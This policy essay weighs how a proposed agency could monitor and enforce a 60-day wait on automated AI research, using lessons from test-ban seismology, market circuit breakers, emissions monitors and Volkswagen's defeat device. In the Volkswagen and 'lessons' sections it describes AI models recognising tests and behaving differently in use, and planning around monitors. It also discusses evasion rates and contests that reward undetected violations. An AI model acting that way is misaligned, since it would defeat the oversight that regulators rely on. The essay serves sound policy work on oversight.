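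Even when a monitoring system works, accepting it is a separate decision. The CTBTO detects and locates events, but the treaty leaves member states to decide whether an event was a nuclear test. The US Senate refused to ratify the treaty in 1999 partly because of concern that small or concealed tests might go undetected, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2019). Monitoring improved considerably afterwards, and after years of rehearsal the network recorded North Korea's sixth test. The treaty still wasn't in force, and there was no agreement on what should follow from a detection.

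### Trading halts after 1987

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6%. The exchanges responded by introducing market-wide circuit breakers, which suspend trading in all shares after a fall of a set size. From 1988, a fall of 250 points stopped trading for one hour and 400 points for two. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by exchanges and trading firms, describes how the exchanges adjusted these figures over the following decades.

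In 1988 the first trigger for the US stock market's circuit breaker was a fall of 250 points in the Dow, which was then 12% of the index. As share prices rose, the same number of points became a smaller percentage. The exchanges raised the first trigger to 350 points in early 1997, but when the breaker first halted trading, on 27 October that year, 350 points was only 4.54% of the index. The Dow had fallen that far on 11 earlier days since 1945. Prices kept falling after the half-hour halt, and a second trigger closed the market for the day. Regulators afterwards found little evidence of the shortage of buyers that would have justified a halt.

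The exchanges switched to percentage triggers in 1998, with the first set at 10%. In May 2010 the Dow fell by about 9% and rebounded within minutes without a halt, so the exchanges lowered the first trigger to 7% and based it on the broader S&P 500 index. Each change corrected the most recent failure. An agency could revise a compute cap in the same way, but only if it could still do so after every failure.

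### The single-stock halts of 24 August 2015

The 2010 crash also led regulators to introduce automatic pauses for individual securities. Under the version the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 2012, software sets a band around a recent reference price and pauses trading for five minutes if the price stays at its edge.

On 24 August 2015, automatic stops halted trading in individual securities 1,278 times, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Of these halts, 1,058 were in exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many companies' shares but trade like a single share. One fund of shares chosen for their unusually steady prices was halted five times in the first half-hour and traded for only 15 to 32 seconds between halts. The whole market fell by less than 6% that day, too little to trigger the market-wide breaker.

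Two safeguards had interfered with each other. Measures meant to prevent a crash kept nearly half of the shares held by the funds from trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened. Traders couldn't tell what the funds were worth, so the funds' prices fell until they triggered pauses of their own. The software also needed a reference price for each security. If nobody had traded a security in the opening auction, the software used the midpoint between what buyers offered and what sellers asked, which could be far from a realistic value. The exchanges later found that most halts were in securities with no opening trade, and they changed the method in July 2016, according to the SEC.

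Testing the funds that looked most fragile might not have exposed the fault. SEC economists found that 302 of 1,569 funds paused that morning, and that a fund's size, usual trading volume, volatility and liquidity didn't predict which ones. An approval hub could fail similarly. If it rejects jobs whenever the model register is slow to respond, and a surge of rejected jobs slows the register further, the two safeguards could stop all lawful research even if no one had broken a rule.

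### China's four days and the halts of March 2020

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. A 5% fall in an index of the country's 300 largest listed companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days. On 7 January, the fall reached 7% one minute after trading resumed from the first halt, DW reported. The regulator withdrew the breaker that day, and its spokesman said "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", as quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016).

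The regulator could have seen from old price records that the circuit breaker would halt trading too often. According to figures from the research firm IHS in the Jamaica Gleaner's *World could face months of Chinese market aftershocks* (2016), it would have done so 20 times in the last quarter of 2015, or on about one trading day in three, which is too often for a measure reserved for emergencies. But the records couldn't have shown how investors would behave once they knew about the breaker, since those prices came from a market without one.

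The US market-wide circuit breaker, unused since 1997, halted trading four times in ten days as Covid-19 spread in March 2020. Each halt covered more than 9,000 securities and lasted 15 minutes. On 16 March the index fell past the 7% threshold one second after the market opened, before most of the stocks in the index had completed an opening auction. The Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Working Group concluded that the breaker had worked as intended and calmed the market.

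The exchanges had rehearsed in industry tests four times a year. While preparing for one in 2019, they discovered that they had different plans for reopening the day after a full closure, and they agreed on a single procedure in March 2020. But the largest futures exchange didn't receive the automatic halt messages. Its staff learned of each halt on a conference call and halted trading manually about a minute late, after about 4,400 contracts had traded. Options exchanges cancelled about 5,000 trades made after the halts. In 2022, a rule change described by the SEC required exchanges to take part in every industry-wide test and report on every market-wide halt.

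It is harder to know whether the halts helped. Prices became less erratic after trading resumed, but they might have done so anyway. In Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, says the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction before the halts and would probably have been fine without them. The working group's members also had an interest in finding that their own system had worked.

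### How a known threshold changes behaviour

Trading halts are meant to slow a panic, but the prospect of one may make people sell sooner, which traders call the "magnet effect". Suppose the index has fallen 6% and trading will stop at 7%. An investor who might need to sell later in the day sells at once, because she risks being unable to if she waits. Others reason the same way, and their sales push the index towards 7%.

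*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a mathematical model of a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, the breaker lowered prices, and volatility rose sharply as the threshold approached. The paper also examines trading in S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020. Volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of further falls all increased as the market neared a halt, which matched the model's predictions. These data are consistent with the magnet effect but don't show that the breaker caused the pattern, because there was no identical market without a breaker for comparison, and frightened investors trade more during a large fall whatever the rules are.

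However, the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group, found that in March 2020 traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The working group also noted that the index fell by 6.07% on 11 March without reaching 7%, and that on other days it fell well past 7% after trading resumed. The working group's arguments are weak, because one day when the index stopped short of 7% can't rule out an effect that only makes a halt more likely, and prices after a halt reveal little about a rush before it.

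Research on China's circuit breaker is also divided. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the breaker failed to stabilise the market and increased volatility, while other work finds no magnet effect between the two thresholds. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that breakers trip so rarely that researchers have had to rely heavily on theory. The safest conclusion is that the magnet effect is plausible and depends on the design. Traders have the most reason to rush to trade before a halt when a low first trigger sits close to a much harsher second one, as in China.

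Developers could rush as well. If a law applied the 60-day wait only to models that finish training after 1 January, companies would try to finish theirs in December. If the agency froze a research account after ten unexplained sessions, and the developer could see that it had reached nine, it might run all its most valuable jobs that afternoon. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes triggering market halts by volatility instead of price, which in theory weakens the magnet effect. The agency might similarly slow an account gradually as unexplained sessions accumulate, so that no single session causes a sudden loss of access.

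### Monitors in chimneys

Continuous emissions monitors at American power plants come closest to a working system of automatic evidence and penalties. The Acid Rain Program, which Congress created in 1990, requires a large plant to hold one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits. Instruments in the chimney sample the gas throughout the year, and the plant sends hourly figures to the Environmental Protection Agency.

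A monitor has to pass certification tests before its readings are accepted. Engineers feed it gases of known concentration, check whether it drifts over seven days, and compare it with a separate reference instrument in at least nine runs. If it reads consistently low, the plant must adjust its figures upwards. The plant repeats a basic calibration every day and the reference comparison once or twice a year.

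Under the same rules, a plant fills a short gap in a reliable monitor's record with the average of the hours before and after. As gaps become longer or more frequent, the substitute figures rise, up to the most the plant could emit. A broken monitor therefore costs the owner money without anyone alleging fraud. This is fairer than Michigan's MiDAS, which treated a missing reply as a sign of guilt. The 60-day agency could extend the wait by two hours for every hour of missing logs, so a developer with a five-hour fault would lose ten hours instead of 60 days.

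A plant without enough allowances at the end of the year owes $2,000 for each excess ton, in 1990 dollars, and must give up allowances from the following year. The law makes the penalty payable without any demand from the agency. This is possible because checking for a violation only requires comparing two numbers, the tons emitted and the allowances held. Compliance has been close to complete.

Even so, certification missed an error for several years. The standard method for checking how fast gas flowed up the chimney gave readings that were too high when the gas swirled, so a monitor could match the reference and still overstate emissions. Plant owners had a reason to look for this error because overstated emissions used up more of their allowances, and the agency approved better methods in 1999. An error that understated emissions might have lasted much longer.

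### Volkswagen's test-recognising software

Regulators tested car emissions by putting a few vehicles on rollers in a laboratory and running them through a fixed, published pattern of speeds. From the 2009 model year, Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States with software that used steering, speed, running time and air pressure to detect this test. The software ran the full emission controls during the test but reduced them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

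The laboratory measured the test cars accurately. If 300 cars had all passed, the results would have supported a failure rate below 1% in the laboratory, but they would not have shown how the cars performed on the road. An AI model that can detect when it is being tested could likewise pass its tests and behave differently in use, even if nobody intended it to.

In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University, who weren't looking for fraud, put portable instruments in ordinary cars and drove them on public roads. They reported in May 2014 that one Volkswagen had emitted 15 to 35 times the emissions limit and another 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update, but California's regulators retested them and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after officials threatened to withhold approval of its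 next models. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

Regulators already knew that manufacturers could do this, because makers of truck engines had settled a similar case in 1998. But the test for cars still worked only if the cars couldn't detect it. Outsiders were able to find the discrepancy without understanding the software, by measuring emissions during ordinary driving with their own equipment. The 60-day agency's random samples of a model's ordinary work could serve the same purpose if the developer can't choose the records.

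### Which lessons carry over to AI development

The supervised objects in these cases differed from an AI model in ways that made the monitoring much easier.

| Supervised object | Does it stay the same? | Can instruments measure what matters? | Who can plan around the monitoring? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underground explosion | Yes | Yes, above a known size | The government that sets it off |
| Stock market | No, traders adapt | Yes, prices are public | Traders, mostly acting separately |
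| Power plant | Largely | Yes, in tons | The owner |
| Diesel car | Yes, until a software update | Yes, on the road | The manufacturer, in advance |
| New AI model doing research | No, a successor may arrive within months | Only partly, because purpose matters | The developer, and possibly the model |

The five years of seismic calibration remain useful because rock carries the vibrations of an explosion just as it did in 1995. An auditor's detection rates, however, go out of date with each new AI model. The agency can still copy the scientists' method of running progressively larger trials and using evaluators who don't operate the system.

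The difference in measurability is just as serious. War on the Rocks cites a comparison by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe between missile silos, which are large and easy to identify, and fermenters, which may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is easy to identify from outside, like a silo, but it is hard to tell what it is being used for, as with a fermenter. Automatic penalties like those for sulphur dioxide could therefore work for missing logs or undeclared compute, but they would be much less safe for an alleged abuse of the safety exemption.

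The least familiar difference is that an AI model may be able to plan. People tried to outwit the earlier systems, but the explosion, the index and the gas could not plan. Volkswagen's engineers had to choose their method of cheating in advance, and the cars repeated it for years, so a single set of road tests exposed it. A capable model might also detect the equivalent of a road test, and act differently in each new kind of test. Seismometers did not help anyone plan a secret explosion, but AI could help a developer hide forbidden work as well as help the agency find it.

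The lessons about organisations carry over best, since they don't depend on what is being supervised. The American exchanges still had gaps between institutions after years of rehearsal, and the agency would have similar gaps between developers, cloud providers and its own officials. During the test-ban negotiations, Foster could say how large an explosion might go unnoticed in granite or tuff, and politicians could then argue about whether to accept the risk, but nobody can yet give a legislature the equivalent figure for hidden AI research.

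## Whether to build the mechanisms before they are needed

Scientists spent 20 years working out how to verify a nuclear test ban before states began signing one in 1996. The 60-day agency may have much less time, and it would have to choose its tools before anyone knows how AI systems will do research a few years from now. *Radical Optionality*, which argues for building the capacity to govern AI early, says that governments may stifle innovation or commit themselves to badly designed rules if they act too soon, with incomplete information, and may no longer be able to govern the technology if they act too late.

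A compute or perplexity threshold chosen in 2023 would already need replacing. But an agency that waits until a model can build its own successor will have no time to test its oversight system by planting 300 violations or running it in shadow for several months, so it will find out whether the system works during the first real emergency.

### How long each part would take

These estimates assume that the money is available and work starts at once.

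| Part | Time until usable | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| New instructions for the auditor | Weeks | One tester needs about two months to stage 300 new violations, and a team needs less |
| Approval hub on ordinary servers | Up to a year | A guess that includes several months of shadow operation |
| Detailed rules under a new law | About 16 months | California's deadline for its rules on private verifiers |
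| Verification hardware that rival states trust | Two years or more | The most optimistic expert consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board |
| Licence checks in most AI chips | About five years | A guess, explained below |

Suppose a chip with a licence check takes two years to reach production, every new AI chip has the check from then on, and the world's AI computing capacity doubles each year. Three years after production starts, chips without the check would provide only an eighth of that capacity, even if nobody had scrapped any. But the owner of 100,000 old chips could still run the same training job as before, so the agency would have to monitor those chips until they wore out.

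The parts that take longest to build, including secure keys in chips, a register of where the chips are, and trained inspectors, would be useful under almost any rule. The thresholds and the auditor's instructions are more likely to suit the wrong technology, but the agency can rewrite those in weeks if the law allows it. A government could therefore start on the slow parts now and settle the thresholds and instructions when it knows more about the models.

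### When the agency might need them

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, reviewed forecasts of automated AI research. OpenAI's Sam Altman aims to have a "true automated researcher" by March 2028. Amodei said in January 2026 that AI might be only one or two years from building its next generation autonomously. In a simple forecast by METR, AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032. In November, Wiblin said in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that growing evidence suggested full automation was possible as soon as 2027.

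If a government approved the whole system in January 2027, the estimates above imply that the hub would be ready by the end of that year and the detailed rules by May 2028. Trusted hardware would follow in 2029 at the earliest, and most chips would have licence checks by about 2032. If the first automated researcher arrived on OpenAI's schedule, the agency would have some software and unfinished rules by then, whereas on METR's schedule it would have nearly the whole system.

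Forecasters also disagree about how much automation would speed up progress. According to the Institute, Anthropic's own benchmarking suggests that its Mythos models started a faster trend, but independent benchmarking by Epoch AI showed no recent speed-up as of August. Even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress if computing power runs short or each further discovery takes more effort. In 2025 METR and the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed eight experts and ten "superforecasters", people with a strong record of prediction, to find out where they disagreed most, but a sample of 18 is too small to settle those disagreements. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary disclosures by companies.

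### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a short statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities might then advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems. No company or country wanted to slow down alone. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* reprints the full text.

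*Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list from the first day, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, later gave the total as 1,324. By an early count that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement.

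The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter's signatories didn't ask for a stop or a pause. They didn't name a threshold, deadline or enforcement method either. This allowed people with opposing views to sign. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that the world might urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban, while a colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping. The letter is therefore good evidence that many insiders want the option to slow down, but it gives little indication of which mechanism they would accept or when they would use it.

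### Five tests for preparation

The Institute for Progress tried to turn the letter's request into policy. In its version of pacing, the government would first set thresholds for the kinds of automated research most likely to cause severe harm. If a company passed one, the government would give it incentives to move staff and compute to safety research or to serving customers. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version of the Institute's report, admit that they aren't certain pacing would do more good than harm. They therefore recommend only preparations that pass five tests:

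- They target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm.
- They slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible.
- They cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous.
- They don't put more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage.
- They don't create a regulator that someone is likely to misuse.

Running the 60-day agency's auditor in shadow would probably pass all five tests, because the auditor's findings would have no effect. Enforcing the wait in only one country might fail the fourth test, since foreign developers could proceed without waiting. Letting software order halts might fail the fifth.

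The tests also leave room for national interest. The Institute's 23 recommendations include tighter controls on chips for China and faster construction of American data centres, which would help the United States whether or not automated research proved dangerous. A Chinese official might dispute that these two measures pass the fourth test.

Six of the recommendations concern verification technology, a field in which, by some optimistic counts, barely 50 people work worldwide. The Institute proposes a consortium of AI companies, philanthropists and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models. It would fund research teams and provide shared hardware for their experiments, because a single rack of advanced AI servers can cost more than $3 million. It would also run a contest:

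1. Judges choose the most promising verification systems and give each team a small computing cluster.
2. The teams make mock agreements with each other, for example to run existing models but not train new ones.
3. A team wins a prize if it breaks an agreement without being caught, or proves that another team broke one.

This would be a planted-violation test in which people have a financial reason to cheat well. The Institute admits that the teams still couldn't match a state's intelligence service. It also suspects that an agreement that companies use reinforcement learning only to make models better aligned may be impossible to verify, even in principle. The safety exemption in the 60-day rule depends on a very similar distinction.

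The consortium would then build a pilot data centre to test whether the tools work together at a reasonable cost. The defence research agency DARPA would develop prototypes, as its predecessor did for the 1963 test-ban treaty, and the National Science Foundation would pay for the underlying science. Intelligence agencies would look for undeclared data centres abroad. Without such tools, the Institute warns, governments that wanted a reliable international agreement might have to shut down whole data centres, and pacing AI development would in practice mean pausing it.

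### How governments could lose the option

In *The Closing Window*, Peter Barnett of MIRI lists 15 developments that could make it harder for governments to restrain AI. He considers only four of them reversible, such as states refusing inspections. He rates six as difficult to reverse, including the spread of chips to untracked owners, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including more efficient training methods and the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model.

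His argument has four steps:

1. Governments can restrict training now because a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips, and most AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.
2. Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given capability, by somewhere between 3 and 60 times a year according to the estimates he cites.
3. A few chips can run a finished model. Training leaves many copies of its weights, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival state that every copy is gone.
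4. Nobody can say in advance where the point of no return lies, so a government that waits for a clear sign may wait too long.

The estimates in the second step give a wide range of deadlines. MIRI's draft treaty would allow at most 16 chips outside a monitored site. A training job that needs 100,000 chips today would fit on 16 after about eight years at the slowest estimated rate, and after just over two years at the fastest. Governments would probably have time to replace most chips in the first case but not in the second.

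The fourth step justifies acting early only if doing so imposes little burden. Barnett thinks his measures would impose little, since none of them halts AI development. Governments would trace existing chips, require companies to report their models' capabilities, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. They could also require that the next generation of chips work only after proving their location. That last measure could become a heavy burden, because a fault in the location check might stop lawful work.

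Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help develop a directly harmful one. The 60-day wait begins only after the new model exists, so if that model could provide such help, the agency would already have missed the easiest moment to intervene.

### Objections and replies

Supporters of a ban fear that a pacing system would make dangerous work look respectable. Nate Soares of MIRI, whom Mowshowitz quotes, argues that a bridge would be closed immediately if experts disagreed about it as they do about AI, where they dispute whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%. He also doubts that security measures could contain a self-improving superintelligence. If he is right, the 60-day wait could do harm, because each model that completed it would seem officially approved, and the considerable public pressure for a ban might fade.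 An open letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence had more than 50,000 signatories, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The reply is that a ban needs enforcement too. Barnett says that slowing AI development takes largely the same infrastructure as halting it, and MIRI itself wants humanity to build an "off switch" and then probably use it. But this argument supports building only the parts that a slowdown and a ban would both use, such as chip registers and inspections. A ban wouldn't need an approval hub or a safety exemption, which exist so that research can continue. The legislature could state that completing the wait isn't evidence that a model is safe, though voters may not notice the distinction.

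A second group may accept that AI is dangerous but expect the controls to serve whoever is already powerful. Large developers can afford to lobby over every threshold, unlike their smaller rivals. Governments may also use the controls for new purposes. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* traces American export controls on AI partly to "compute governance", the idea of controlling AI development through its hardware, and partly to the decision to make China the main target. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint would concentrate power or unwisely give authoritarian states an advantage, and that a botched attempt could cause a backlash without making anyone safer. It still concludes that people should try hard to gain the ability to steer or restrain AI.

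Refusing to prepare might only postpone these powers until an emergency. Wiblin expects that after a serious AI incident, the typical legislator in the debate will know less about AI than those involved now, and may want to punish the companies. The Institute for Progress fears crude measures such as a ban on new data centres. Safeguards like divided keys and public logs are easier to negotiate before a crisis. That is a good reason to write the law early, but a weaker reason to install the power to halt research early, because a government could abuse that power once it exists. The agency could build and test its auditor first.

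People who expect slower progress can cite Epoch's benchmarking and point out that much of the evidence for a speed-up comes from AI companies themselves. In their view, governments would be designing rules for a problem that may never arise or may take a different form. A wait could also needlessly delay new medicines and other benefits.

If they are right, the agency will have more time for testing, and preparation costs little. The Institute wants CAISI to have at least $84 million a year, or about $500 million over the six years from 2027 to 2032. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the country will need the system. The spending would be worthwhile if having the system ready prevented more than $10 billion of damage in that case ($500 million ÷ 0.05). This calculation covers only preparation. If an unnecessary wait were enforced, developers would also lose 60 days of research on each new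 model, so this argument doesn't justify starting enforcement now.

The last objection is that an untested system could create false confidence. If ministers believed that the 60-day agency would catch every violation, they might let developers take risks they would otherwise forbid. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) that people's capacity to check AI systems isn't growing as fast as the systems' capabilities.

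The agency's invented safety case gives a rough idea of when this would make things worse. A system that stops 76% of violations lets 24% through, so developers would have to attempt more than four times as many violations before more got through than with no system (1 ÷ 0.24 ≈ 4.2). If the system stops only 10% of attempts by developers determined to evade it, an increase of about 11% in those attempts would cancel its effect on them.

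A system that a government installs in a hurry during a crisis would be the least tested, and people would badly want to believe it worked. Building early gives the agency time to measure the system's miss rate and report it to ministers. But this helps only if someone runs the tests and publishes the failures. Otherwise, ministers would have longer to come to rely on a system that may not work.

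### What existed by December 2026

Several American states had passed laws on AI safety or private audits, but no law authorised software to halt AI research. Companies had accepted some outside tests of their monitoring, and Anthropic planned its own 14-day wait, but these arrangements were voluntary.

Congress was still considering bills that would supply some of the evidence the 60-day agency needs. According to the Institute for Progress, the Frontier Act would make developers report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and send the government confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The AI Incident Reporting Act would require reports on internal models with a demonstrated ability to materially speed up AI research.

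The annual defence bill had advanced further in Congress, but its incident reporting would cover only the Defense Department's own AI. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that the House passed it on 22 July, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate on the Senate's own version failed. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* was still comparing the House bill with a Senate committee's version.

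The Trump administration had begun some preparatory work. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that the administration's Super Intelligence Force first met in October. The force commissioned a report on AI risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models, and told an official, Emil Michael, to set up incident reporting. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that CAISI's head had resigned in July after three months in the job.

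Much of the rest had only been proposed. In November, Wiblin listed proper funding for CAISI among the measures Congress could attach to a must-pass bill. The verification consortium, its contest and its pilot data centre were recommendations. The National Science Foundation had set aside $1.5 billion over ten years for a programme of independent laboratories, but using them for verification research was only the Institute's suggestion. Dille (2026) reported in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* that Chamber of Progress, a technology policy group, wanted the Congress that takes office in January to act. Wiblin advised people to draft good laws before then, because the next serious incident could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to pass them.
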